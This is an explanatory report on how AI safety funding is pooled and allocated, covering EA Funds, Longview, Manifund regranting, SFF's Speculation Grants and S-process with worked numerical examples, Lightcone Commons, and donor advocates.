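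The new fund makes small, early grants, usually between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It rarely goes above $300,000 and doesn't expect to exceed about $1 million. The fund argues that AI companies' founders and staff may soon give away a lot of money, but that only organisations that can hire people will be able to use large sums, and the field has too few of them. New organisations usually begin with a small grant, and $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. The fund's managers accept that most of their grants will achieve little, and hope that a few great successes will make up for the rest.

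The fund also takes applications from anyone, at any time. Coefficient increasingly decides what the field lacks and then looks for someone to build it, which only works for gaps a grantmaker has already noticed. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have thought to ask for.

It is too early to say whether full-time staff will choose better grants. The seed money would pay for only a little over 20 grants of the old fund's average size. The fund aims to reply to applicants within six to eight weeks but has warned them to expect longer. It hadn't published any grants by 1 November, nearly three months after its launch. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the fund by its reports, not by the launch announcement.

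### What small donors have lost

Longview was closing its fund for small donors, the Emerging Challenges Fund, at about the same time. It had opened the fund in August 2022 so that anyone could support work on extreme risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. The fund has granted more than $3.5 million. In 2025 it made six grants, for work such as testing what AI systems can do and holding discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Longview wanted the fund to make grants whose value it could easily explain to the public, and left riskier or confidential projects to its private funds.

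Longview Philanthropy explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running a public fund well takes sustained attention, and that its strength is in advising major donors. It stopped accepting new donations to the fund and suggested giving to the Risks and Resilience Fund at Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate and evaluates the funds it recommends.

This suggestion left donors with another problem, because since 2023 the Risks and Resilience Fund had passed its money to only two funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, and both were now closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can's researchers approached eight grantmakers to find replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation in 2026. They plan to evaluate others, including the Transformative AI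 Fund, in early 2027. Until then, the Risks and Resilience Fund will hold much or all of the money donors give from October onwards.

A small donor who wants to support alignment can still give to the Transformative AI Fund, or pick a project or regrantor on Manifund. Giving What We Can lists the fund as an option but hasn't evaluated it and so doesn't yet recommend it. The organization still thinks pooled funds with specialist grantmakers are generally the best choice for donors in this area, as it explains in *Effective Altruism Funds*.

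### Pooled funds for large donors

Pooled funds for wealthier donors have grown over the same period. Astralis Foundation combines money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, mainly in a fund called Shared Horizons, and says no single donor dominates. It refuses money from governments, major AI companies and their employees, and political parties active in AI policy. Astralis supports AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia, including China. In its first 18 months it raised more than $30 million and spent it on just over 15 grantees, or roughly $2 million each. In 2026 it had raised more than $60 million by August and was aiming for about $100 million.

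The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is closer to one person choosing grants for a group of donors. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023 and runs it with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. It has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. The fund tries to move fast on urgent projects. Zhang can also use loans and investments where most funds would make a grant. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* mentions a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch and a $400,000 investment in the company Equistamp. By default, any proceeds go back into Zhang's Manifund account so he can reuse the money.

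| Fund | Who can give | How projects reach it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Anyone | Open application | About $1M to start |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Anyone, until it closed to new donations | Longview's own research | $1.5M received in 2025 |
| Astralis, mainly Shared Horizons | Donors who meet its gift policy | No unsolicited requests | About $100M planned for 2026 |
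| Tactical Opportunities Fund | No formal route; donors contact Zhang | No open application | More than $30M raised since 2023 |

### Why the public funds shrank

The simplest explanation is that small donors take a lot of work for the money they bring. The Emerging Challenges Fund's 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million, about 2% of what Longview directed in 2025. Two clients at Longview's $1 million minimum for advice would bring in more. As more rich people become interested in AI safety, Longview gives up more by spending an hour on a public fund instead of advising them.

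The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund faced the same pressure on their time, and gave up running the fund because they had better uses for that time. They still had millions of dollars unspent, so a loss of donors wasn't the reason. Several planned to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. In both cases, the evidence points to a shortage of people willing to run a public fund. We don't know how much more small donors would have given to a well-staffed one.

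Parikh's point about new competitors is also right, at least for small grants. BlueDot Impact, which began by running courses on AI safety, now makes more small grants than the Long-Term Future Fund ever did. Its Rapid Grants programme offers up to $20,000 for a project, event or trip, up from $10,000 in an earlier version. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about five days. By late November 2026, it had made 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. Applicants with ties to BlueDot's courses or the wider safety community are more likely to succeed, and grantees send a short report when they finish.

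BlueDot's *Grants* also lists larger awards of $20,000 to $200,000 for people changing careers, journalists and founders. The four programmes have given about $12 million, almost all of it in 2026, though some of that went to biosecurity. In its best years the Long-Term Future Fund gave about half as much. In September Coefficient transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it.

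A researcher who needs $5,000 is therefore probably better off than in 2024, but a donor who wants to give $500 is worse off. Much of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient, so large donors now pay for many of the small grants that a public fund used to make.

### Regranting through Manifund

Regranting is another way to find small projects without a large staff. Manifund took the idea partly from the FTX Future Fund and SFF, and has run an AI safety programme every year since 2023. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Each regrantor starts with a budget of $100,000 or more and typically makes grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The money can arrive in less than a week.

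Manifund argues that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". A full-time grantmaker funds the best projects they know of first, so their last grants are much weaker than their first. A researcher with a new budget can start with the one or two excellent people they know. The researcher doesn't have to be better at judging projects overall, as long as they know of a good one that the professional has missed.

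Manifund therefore advises regrantors to look for small projects within their own networks and usually to avoid organisations that have already raised $1 million, because larger funders will know about those. If a regrantor pays for something Coefficient would have funded, the main effect may be to save Coefficient money. Manifund also mostly avoids inviting professional grantmakers. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, partly because Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000.

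Local knowledge can also bring bias. As an example of good regranting, Manifund says it would rather see Evan Hubinger fund researchers he has mentored in the MATS training programme than fund MATS itself. Hubinger knows their work better than an outside grantmaker could, but he also has a personal interest in their success. Manifund also lets regrantors fund their own projects, though it checks these grants more closely. Publishing the grants lets outsiders object, but usually only after the decision.

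Manifund hoped to raise at least $2 million for another programme of 10 to 15 regrantors in 2026. A more ambitious $5 million plan would give $200,000 each to 15 people with a good record and $50,000 each to 20 more. If a new regrantor chose badly, the donors would lose at most $50,000, and Manifund could decline to renew the budget. Trying out a regrantor therefore costs less than hiring a full-time grantmaker.

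Donors can support the whole programme or choose particular regrantors. Manifund asks for 5% towards its own costs. People with at least $50,000 to give can also become regrantors with their own money. The software engineer from the first section, who has $100,000, could do this if she came to know the field well enough. She would choose the researcher herself, and Manifund would handle the grant agreement, fiscal sponsorship and payment.

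### Speculation Grants

SFF uses individual grantors, whom it calls Speculators (SFF, 2025), to get money to projects before its slower grant rounds finish. About 40 Speculators can each direct around $400,000 to $500,000, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of an application. The money comes from Tallinn, and the Speculators never hold it.

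These grants are advances on what a project may later get through the S-process, in which several evaluators' judgements determine the amounts. Suppose a project receives $50,000 from a Speculator and the recommendation in the next round is $120,000. SFF subtracts the advance and pays the remaining $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the project keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more.

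SFF then adjusts the Speculator's budget according to how highly the evaluators rate the grant. In SFF's example, Alice begins with $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. The evaluators judge that her grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done at the rate of the most valuable dollar in the round. Tallinn separately decides how much to spend refilling all the Speculators' budgets. If he spends three times the total rated value of their grants, Alice receives $99,000 and ends with $249,000. With the same multiplier, her budget would shrink after any $50,000 grant that the evaluators rated below about $16,700.

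Alice can therefore increase her budget by predicting what the evaluators will like. If she is also an evaluator in the round, SFF excludes her own ratings when it settles her grants. She can still back projects that the evaluators are unlikely to value, but she would then have a smaller budget later. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warned that these grants reflect individual judgements and may not match the fund's long-term vision.

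Speculators also influence which projects the evaluators consider, because a Speculation Grant guarantees a place in the next round. More than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add an application that no Speculator supported, but they have to evaluate it themselves.

### Direct grantors and the reimbursement rule

Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement for an early grant but kept the idea of an advance. A funder can give a budget to a "direct grantor", who may pay a project immediately. The funder can review each grant first, have Lightcone's staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out without review. Lightcone limited these grants in its first round, but it eventually wants most successful applicants to get some money within one or two weeks.

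If a grantor advances $10,000 to a project, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project refills the grantor's budget. The table shows four possible results for a grantor who starts with $100,000, assuming the advance doesn't change how much the round allocates.

| Next round allocates | Project receives in total | Extra money due to the advance | Grantor's budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
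| $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| $4,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $94,000 |
| Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The grantor's budget falls by exactly the amount of extra money the project gets. A grantor who always gets the whole budget back has only helped projects receive money sooner. That can still matter a great deal, since a researcher with another job offer may not be able to wait for the round. An advance also protects the project if the evaluators turn it down.

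But a grantor can keep a full budget and a perfect record by backing projects that are sure to get funding anyway. Suppose Anna and Ben each start with $100,000 and spend their whole budget before each of four rounds. Anna picks well-known groups that the evaluators always support in full, so her budget refills every time and she advances $400,000 in total. Ben picks unknown researchers, and the evaluators refill only 30% of what he spends each time. He advances about $142,000 and has less than $1,000 left at the end. About $99,000 of Ben's advances is money that the projects would not otherwise have received, compared with none of Anna's.

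Ben isn't necessarily the better grantor. The evaluators may have been right to reject most of his projects, in which case his donor paid for weak research. The rule can't distinguish a bad project from a good one that the evaluators failed to appreciate, or show whether Anna's groups needed their money early.

To make risk-taking less costly, Lightcone encourages funders to refund part of a grant that almost succeeded in the round. It also suggests larger budgets for grantors whose choices the evaluators rate very highly. Larger budgets could make Anna's strategy more attractive, because the basic rule never pays her back more than she advanced. SFF's formula already has this weakness, since a Speculator can profit from a popular project whether or not it needed the advance. A funder could correct for this by asking what the project would have done without the early money, and giving little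 credit if it would have waited.

Faster rounds would make Anna's advances even less useful. Lightcone now aims for a round every month, and Habryka hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. An advance that takes one or two weeks would then save a successful project very little time. A direct grantor would add the most by backing projects that the evaluators might reject, but those are the grants that deplete the budget.

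SFF has so far relied partly on trust to prevent gaming. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants for SFF, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* on his blog thezvi that SFF has been unusually good at getting people not to game the system and at shutting out those who try. He thinks Lightcone Commons will need the same norm. It may be harder to maintain there, because any funder can invite anyone to be a direct grantor.

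## The S-process: many evaluators competing for donors' trust

Speculators and direct grantors pay out advances on decisions that SFF and Lightcone Commons make later through the S-process. The managers of a pooled fund usually have to agree on each grant, but evaluators in the S-process don't. Each evaluator sets out how they would spend any given amount, and the funders decide how much money to spend according to each plan. The "S" stands for simulation, because a funder can see, before committing any money, which grants would result from trusting one evaluator more than another.

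### How the algorithm turns opinions into grants

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), each evaluator begins by drawing a curve for each applicant that shows the value of an additional dollar as the applicant receives more. Most curves slope downwards. The algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn, each time giving part of the evaluator's budget to the applicant for whom an additional dollar is worth most on that evaluator's curves.

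Suppose an evaluator called Maya has $200,000 to divide between two applicants, Alpha and Beta. She values the next dollar at 10 − 5a for Alpha and 6 − b for Beta, where a and b are the amounts they have received so far, in units of $100,000. Alpha's next dollar is worth more at first, so the algorithm gives Alpha the first $80,000. This lowers the value of Alpha's next dollar to 6, the same as Beta's, and the algorithm then keeps the two values equal. Alpha's value falls five times as fast per dollar, so Beta gets $5 for every $1 that goes to Alpha. The remaining $120,000 splits into $100,000 for Beta and $20,000 for Alpha.

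Each applicant therefore ends up with $100,000, and another dollar would be worth 5 at either. Solving 10 − 5a = 6 − b with a + b = 2 gives the same answer. By Maya's curves, this split does 13 units of good, while giving the whole $200,000 to either applicant would do only 10.

Suppose a second evaluator, Omar, has $100,000 and gives it all to Beta. Maya's first dollar to Beta is now worth 5 instead of 6, because Omar's money already pays for Beta's best work. She now gives about $117,000 to Alpha and $83,000 to Beta. Beta receives about $183,000 in total, so Omar's $100,000 raised its income by only about $83,000.

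Maya's and Omar's budgets depend on how much the funder trusts them. The funder draws curves for evaluators just as evaluators do for applicants, and these curves usually slope downwards too. If the funder has $300,000 and values the next dollar at 8 − 2m through Maya and 6 − 2n through Omar, where m and n are their budgets in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the two values are equal when Maya has $200,000 and Omar has $100,000.

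SFF's evaluators then meet to discuss their disagreements. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. Evaluators can change their curves until the end of the last meeting. Suppose Omar persuades Maya that a project much like Alpha has already failed, and she lowers her curve for Alpha to 7 − 5a. Alpha's grant drops to about $67,000. The funder is impressed with Omar and moves $50,000 of Maya's budget to him.

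| Stage | Maya to Alpha | Maya to Beta | Omar to Beta | Beta's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya alone | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Omar joins | $117,000 | $83,000 | $100,000 | $183,000 |
| Maya changes her mind about Alpha | $67,000 | $133,000 | $100,000 | $233,000 |
| The funder moves $50,000 to Omar | $67,000 | $83,000 | $150,000 | $233,000 |

The funder's change of mind doesn't affect how much either applicant receives. Maya was already funding Beta, so when Omar gives Beta $50,000 more, she gives $50,000 less. A funder's choice between two evaluators matters only when they disagree about where the next dollar should go. In this example, Omar changed the grants by persuading Maya, and his larger budget had no effect on them.

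The funder makes the final decision and can adjust or ignore the recommended amounts. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn gave $1 million to physicist Max Tegmark's group at MIT before the round had finished, and the S-process later recommended $223,000. Because the curves continue beyond the funder's budget, they can also guide other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the evaluators would have funded with more money than Tallinn provided.

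### Why one enthusiast can be enough

Suppose three evaluators have equal budgets. The first values project X at 9 and the other two value it at 0, while all three value project Y at 4. Y has the higher average, 4 against 3, so a fund that ranked projects by average score would pay for Y first. In the S-process, the first evaluator pays for X and the other two pay for Y. SFF wants to fund projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so it warns that its grants don't represent the evaluators' average opinion.

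The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve evaluators: six in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track on preventing concentrations of power, and three in a Fairness Track on using AI to help the disempowered. PIBBSS, which supports alignment researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences, was recommended for $1,014,000. Of this, $1,002,000 came from the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. Most of the award was a matching pledge, so PIBBSS had to raise money elsewhere to collect that part.

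SFF publishes totals by track, so more than one of the three Freedom evaluators may have backed PIBBSS. Other evaluators may also have liked it more than the figures suggest, because once the Freedom Track had put in $1 million, another dollar for PIBBSS was worth less on everyone's curves, and they could spend their own budgets elsewhere. But PIBBSS didn't need broad support to get a large grant.

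Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, received a similar amount with wider backing. The Main Track provided $477,000 of the $1,133,000 and the Freedom Track provided $441,000. The other $216,000 came from the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves average those of all the other evaluators.

The simulated evaluator helps projects that many people like but few put first. FAR AI, an alignment research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, and no track gave it more than $170,000. Consensus had somewhat more influence in 2026, when the simulated evaluator directed 16% of the money, up from about 10% in 2025.

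Evaluators can publicly object to a recommendation but can't stop it. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received $667,000 even though at least two evaluators disowned the recommendation. The lack of a veto protects unusual projects from a hostile majority, but it also means that if one trusted evaluator misjudges a harmful project, the others have to persuade that evaluator or the funder.

### SFF's rounds keep exceeding their estimates

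Before each round starts, SFF publishes an estimated range for how much it will distribute. Every main round since late 2022 has distributed more than the top of that range, as its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the later results show.

| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | $8M | $10M |
| First half of 2023 | $10M | $21M |
| Second half of 2023 | $9M–$21M | $21.3M |
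| 2024 | $5M–$15M | $19.9M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.9M |
| 2026 | $14M–$28M | $63.6M |

The late 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, an earlier S-process round run by Lightcone Infrastructure. The 2025 and 2026 totals each include about $0.5 million in Speculation Grants that went beyond what the evaluators later recommended. The evaluators recommended $34.33 million for 2025 and $63.13 million for 2026.

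One reason for the gap is that funders choose the total at the end, after they have seen what the evaluators want to fund. The evaluators may be persuading them to give more than they had planned, or SFF may be setting cautious estimates to avoid disappointing applicants. The figures fit both explanations. A simpler explanation for the 2026 gap is that Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder, as the Future of Life Institute had in 2023. Moskovitz provided $29.03 million and Tallinn $34.10 million, according to Manifund, though Tallinn's share alone was still above the top of the estimate.

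The estimates for individual tracks were much less accurate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the Main Track to direct $10 million to $20 million in 2026 and each of the smaller tracks $2 million to $4 million. The Main Track directed $13.49 million, the Fairness Track $8.02 million and the Freedom Track $31.22 million, nearly eight times its upper estimate. That is about $10.4 million per Freedom evaluator and $2.2 million per Main evaluator.

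Funders assign money to evaluators, who can recommend any eligible application, so the funders had not necessarily become much more interested in freedom. In 2025 the Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, but all the applications aimed at freedom, including those also aimed at fairness, received only $11.82 million, so at least $2 million of the Freedom evaluators' money must have gone to other work. SFF said that the tracks had become less meaningful that year. An applicant would learn more from knowing which evaluators the funders trust, but that isn't settled until the end of the round.

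### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons adapts the S-process for a larger and changing group of funders. Evaluators enter a "funding order" instead of drawing curves. For example, an order might give money to Alpha until another dollar there is only as good as a dollar to Beta, then to both. Funders can list evaluators, projects or both in their own orders. When several funders want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

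Suppose one funder has $3 million and wants a project to receive $100,000. Another has $1 million and wants the same project to receive $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder covers the last $50,000 alone. Each pays $75,000 in total, which is 2.5% of the larger budget and 7.5% of the smaller. Both do better than they would alone, since the larger funder would have paid $100,000 for a smaller project and the smaller funder would have paid the whole $150,000.

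The rule is meant to solve a problem that Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes. Investors want to get into a good company early, but donors want to give last, because if someone else pays for a good project, they can spend their own money on things only they care about.

Bill-splitting reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it. If the smaller funder hid its interest, the larger one would pay the full $100,000, and the smaller could then send $50,000 outside the platform. The project would still get $150,000, and the smaller funder would save $25,000. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that people can't game the system without making it obvious. That seems right for evaluators, because the other participants can see their funding orders by default, but a funder's private gift some months later would be harder to spot.

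Funders can read every application and almost every evaluation before they promise any money, and they can leave at any time until the round closes. If one of them changes their final budget or order, the others can change theirs in response, and the round ends only when they all approve. If they keep changing in response to each other, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. Once the amounts are final, funders have two months to pay, and Lightcone permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

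No funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Lightcone can refuse to process a payment through its own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the project directly.

Several of Lightcone's other rules are reactions to SFF's.

| | SFF's 2026 main round | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Getting considered | Speculation Grant, or an evaluator adds the project | Open application, or an evaluator adds the project |
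| What evaluators must read | Skim about 200 applications and assess at least 50 | Whatever they choose |
| Meetings | Required | Optional |
| From deadline to decision | About five months | About two months planned for the first round |
| Individuals without a charity | Must find a fiscal sponsor before applying | Lightcone can sponsor them |

The application has four required sections, and applicants can keep editing it after they submit. Lightcone's staff read every application first and give it ratings of one to five stars. This saves evaluators time but gives the staff some influence over what gets read. One commenter asked how much the ratings would affect where the money goes. An obscure project at Lightcone could fail to get past the staff's screening, whereas in SFF at least one evaluator investigates every application.

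Funders pay an extra 5% on top of each grant, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluator who recommended the grant. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. Lightcone expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours on each round. Habryka personally chooses the evaluators, except for any that funders bring themselves. The 15 he had confirmed by November included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander and Habryka himself.

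Lightcone first expected its opening round to grant $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Manifund reports that the expected total had risen to about $45 million by 1 November, and Lightcone had decided the grants by mid-November. Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events, announced that it would receive $275,000. If the round reached $45 million, the 15 evaluators directed an average of $3 million each, worth $60,000 in fees at the full rate. The actual average fee would be lower because Lightcone reduces or waives its fees for some funders.

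### Complaints about SFF's 2026 round

In July 2026, before SFF's funders had made their decisions, an evaluator in the round published *SFF is very suboptimal*. The evaluator liked the basic idea of the S-process but thought SFF carried it out badly. They guessed that SFF's grants do more than half as much good as a better system could with the same budget. They also thought SFF was much better than nothing, leaving aside any competitors it may have discouraged.

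The main complaint was about time. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work and asked them to spend one of those hours scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The critic didn't read a single application in full and often saw colleagues working from AI summaries. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, replied that evaluators only had to skim most of the applications and divided the closer reading among themselves. It said that, apart from the extra skimming, the required work was the same as the year before.

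But SFC also confirmed that the number of applications had risen from about 120 to about 200. SFF had 12 evaluators in both years. If they had all kept to 30 hours, their combined time per application would have fallen from three hours to less than two. They would also have directed about $175,000 per hour of work.

The critic also doubted that the curves always reflected what evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator had drawn curves that fell to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant, so the algorithm would assign no value to money beyond that point, even for an organisation that could use $5 million well. After the critic objected, the evaluator raised some of the limits. A colleague who thought they might be that evaluator said the limits made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post. Most errors of this kind would be harder to spot. The algorithm's results can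 only be as good as the curves, and many evaluators were drawing them for the first time.

SFC's reply was strongest on the software. The critic wrote that the software regularly deleted notes. SFC checked its edit log and found that one of the critic's notes had reverted to an older version and three had lost some text. A bug had also stopped three evaluators from scoring every application, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The critic had blamed AI for confusing project names, but SFC said its staff had written them.

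On speed, SFC pointed out that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, well before the round ended. Early approvals help projects with small or urgent needs, but do less for a group that can't start or expand until it has a year's funding, as in the critic's example. SFC also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications and leave evaluators with even more to read. One commenter, used to US National Institutes of Health applications, found SFF's form much easier, though repetitive.

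Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants in four SFF rounds, gives a more favourable account. He writes that the 2026 round had better tools, more money and much better projects to fund than earlier ones, and that he would gladly have given his chosen projects far more than the round could afford. But he thinks the critic's specific complaints were valid. He has consistently worked more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and with over 200 applications he found the process "was clearly breaking down".

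The critic and Mowshowitz therefore agree that SFF asked too much of its evaluators but disagree about how much that matters. Neither has shown how more time would have changed the grants. Both looked forward to Lightcone Commons, where Mowshowitz is an evaluator and can earn fees. Letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field should relieve the overload they describe, but it won't make evaluators better at drawing curves or ordering projects.

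### Compared with a foundation

A donor who dislikes SFF's workload could run the S-process better or give the money to a foundation with permanent staff. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the same critic, compares these options without choosing one. Habryka commented on the draft.

Habryka's main argument is that the S-process lets donors hear criticism that foundation staff would keep to themselves. Foundation staff share a reputation, so they have reason to defend one another's grants to the donor. S-process evaluators have separate reputations and often very different views, and they can win a funder's trust by finding mistakes in each other's work. The critic worried that evaluators competing to impress the funder might say what the funder wants to hear and prefer grants that will look good to the funder on inspection. Lightcone's fee adds to this pressure, because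 evaluators earn more when funders trust them with more money.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how well the funder can judge an argument. Lightcone suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator should spend about ten hours reading evaluations and following debates. That may be enough to notice who answers objections and who avoids them, but it is unlikely to show whether a research idea is sound, which is what the funder wanted help judging. A funder of a foundation whose staff present a united view would have even less information to judge by.

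The S-process also leaves more power with the donor. A funder who loses confidence in an evaluator can give them no budget in the next round, which is much easier than reforming a foundation. But evaluators who may have no budget next round can't promise much to grantees. Coefficient could promise Resolution extra money if Resolution's hiring went well, while an SFF evaluator doesn't know their own budget until the round is almost over.

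This makes it harder to influence what grantees do. A foundation can offer a group money on condition that it drops a risky project, but an S-process evaluator can usually only say they would like it dropped. The group can't know how much money that evaluator will control in future. Restricting a grant to one purpose is possible in theory, but the critic thinks it is tricky to arrange.

Confidential work is also difficult when so many people take part. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all see applications by default. Evaluators can restrict who sees their notes, but this gives other evaluators less chance to criticise them. A project that needs secrecy is probably better off with a private fund such as Longview's.

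SFF's defenders can fairly say the critic exaggerated in claiming that SFF has no institutional knowledge, meaning experience that stays with an organisation when people leave. A reply to the post pointed out that 3 to 6 of the 6 to 12 evaluators in each round have usually served before, and that SFC's staff and 30 to 40 Speculators stay on from year to year. Habryka thinks an S-process could eventually build up more knowledge than Coefficient has, though he admits this is unproven. Coefficient's investigators follow particular grantees between rounds, but nobody at SFF is responsible for doing so. Each evaluator has to work out afresh how an organisation is doing, often without information that professional grantmakers already have.

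The S-process is probably weakest at active grantmaking. One commenter observed that an evaluator who works for three months and then returns to another job can't recruit people for a new project or make commitments on the funder's behalf. Another, who had been looking for projects in reproductive genetics, wrote that each such grant took at least days of work, and more often weeks or months, much of which could be wasted without a funder's promise to pay for good results. They contrasted this with the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create molecular biology by spending a lot of its own money to recruit scientists and build institutions.

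SFF and Lightcone have partial remedies. Speculators and direct grantors can seek out projects and pay them at once, though the same commenter thought their budgets were too small for many biology projects. In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee to make grants without waiting for applications. Lightcone's evaluators can recommend groups that never applied, and they have more reason to look for such groups because they can stay on from round to round. None of these measures gives an evaluator the authority to tell a potential founder that funding is available.

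The critic concedes that large foundations tend to become cautious and settle on one view of what matters, and a project outside that view may have nowhere else to go. A donor worried about this can give through both a foundation and the S-process. Lightcone also lets foundations take part as funders, and their staff can serve as evaluators. Moskovitz has given the S-process a real trial, but far more of his AI giving still goes through Coefficient. His $29 million for SFF and planned $5 million for Lightcone's first round together equal about 3% of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI in 2026.

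## Advocates who recruit and guide donors

Before a funder joins an S-process round or calls a donor advisor, an advocate has usually persuaded them that AI alignment needs their money. Advocates don't control that money, though some have a say over it through other roles.

### Influence without control

What happens to the money when someone changes their mind helps show whether they are acting as an advocate. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes guides to nonprofits on his blog and evaluates applications for SFF. If he changes his mind about a charity he recommended on the blog, its funding stays the same until a reader decides to stop giving. If he lowers his curve for the same charity during an SFF round, the algorithm can cut its grant, although the funder makes the final decision. He is an advocate on the blog and an evaluator in the round, and a charity's income may depend on his opinion in both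 roles.

Someone who runs an organisation that needs donations can also be an advocate. Jeff Kaufman directs SecureBio Detection, a project to spot new pathogens early. In December 2025 he suggested that donations would be worth more before Anthropic's staff became rich than afterwards. He fits the definition of an advocate because he controls how his project spends a donation, but not whether anyone makes one. His argument may be right and also good for his project, so donors can't judge whether advice is disinterested just by knowing that it comes from an advocate.

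Staff at a fund seeking donors can change roles within one conversation. A Longview employee who convinces a donor that advanced AI is dangerous is an advocate. If the donor then asks for a list of possible grants, the employee becomes a donor advisor, and if the donor puts $1 million into one of Longview's private funds, Longview becomes the grantmaker. The donor may experience all this as a single relationship, but being persuasive about the danger is weak evidence of being good at choosing grants.

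### How advocates reach donors

Pledges mainly affect how much people give. Giving What We Can asks people to publicly pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell of Anthropic have all signed, and dozens or even hundreds of their colleagues almost certainly have too. The pledge isn't legally binding, and donors can keep it without funding AI alignment, for example by spending the whole 10% on malaria nets.

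Will MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can, also helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The movement's local groups and conferences introduce possible donors to people who already have strong views about where money should go. Anthropic has closer ties to the movement than its rivals do. Nearly 30 of its employees registered for one such conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But three of them were recruiters, and the group was less than 1% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed by November, so most of the staff will hear about charities some other way.

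Public guides go further than pledges by naming particular charities. From 2016 to 2021 a pseudonymous writer called Larks published a yearly review of alignment research, organisation by organisation, and then chose where to donate. Larks usually encoded the choice in a simple cipher so that readers would reach their own conclusions first. Mowshowitz wrote his Big Nonprofits Posts of 2024 and 2025 after evaluating applications in SFF rounds, and he plans a third for 2026. Readers benefit from his study of applications that most of them could never see. However, they also depend on judgements he made in a hurry, and he is less likely to know about groups that never applied to SFF.

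It's unclear whether these guides moved much money. On thezvi, Mowshowitz gives no figure for donations that followed his posts. Even a precise figure would include people who had already chosen a listed charity before reading the guide. Guide writers could learn more by asking donors where they would otherwise have given.

The evidence is better for GiveWell, though it doesn't rate alignment charities. GiveWell selects charities by estimating how much good each donation does, and publishes its reasoning so donors can check it. Oliver Habryka told Austin Chen, who was starting an incubator for AI safety software projects, that this openness helped Dustin Moskovitz trust GiveWell's team with much larger sums, through what became Coefficient. Amodei was also an early follower. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that critics of the company recently dug up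 a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog in which he explained one of his own donations. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

A guide can move very large sums and even lead donors to causes it doesn't cover. But alignment guides can't easily copy GiveWell's method, because nobody has a credible estimate of how much good $1,000 of interpretability research does.

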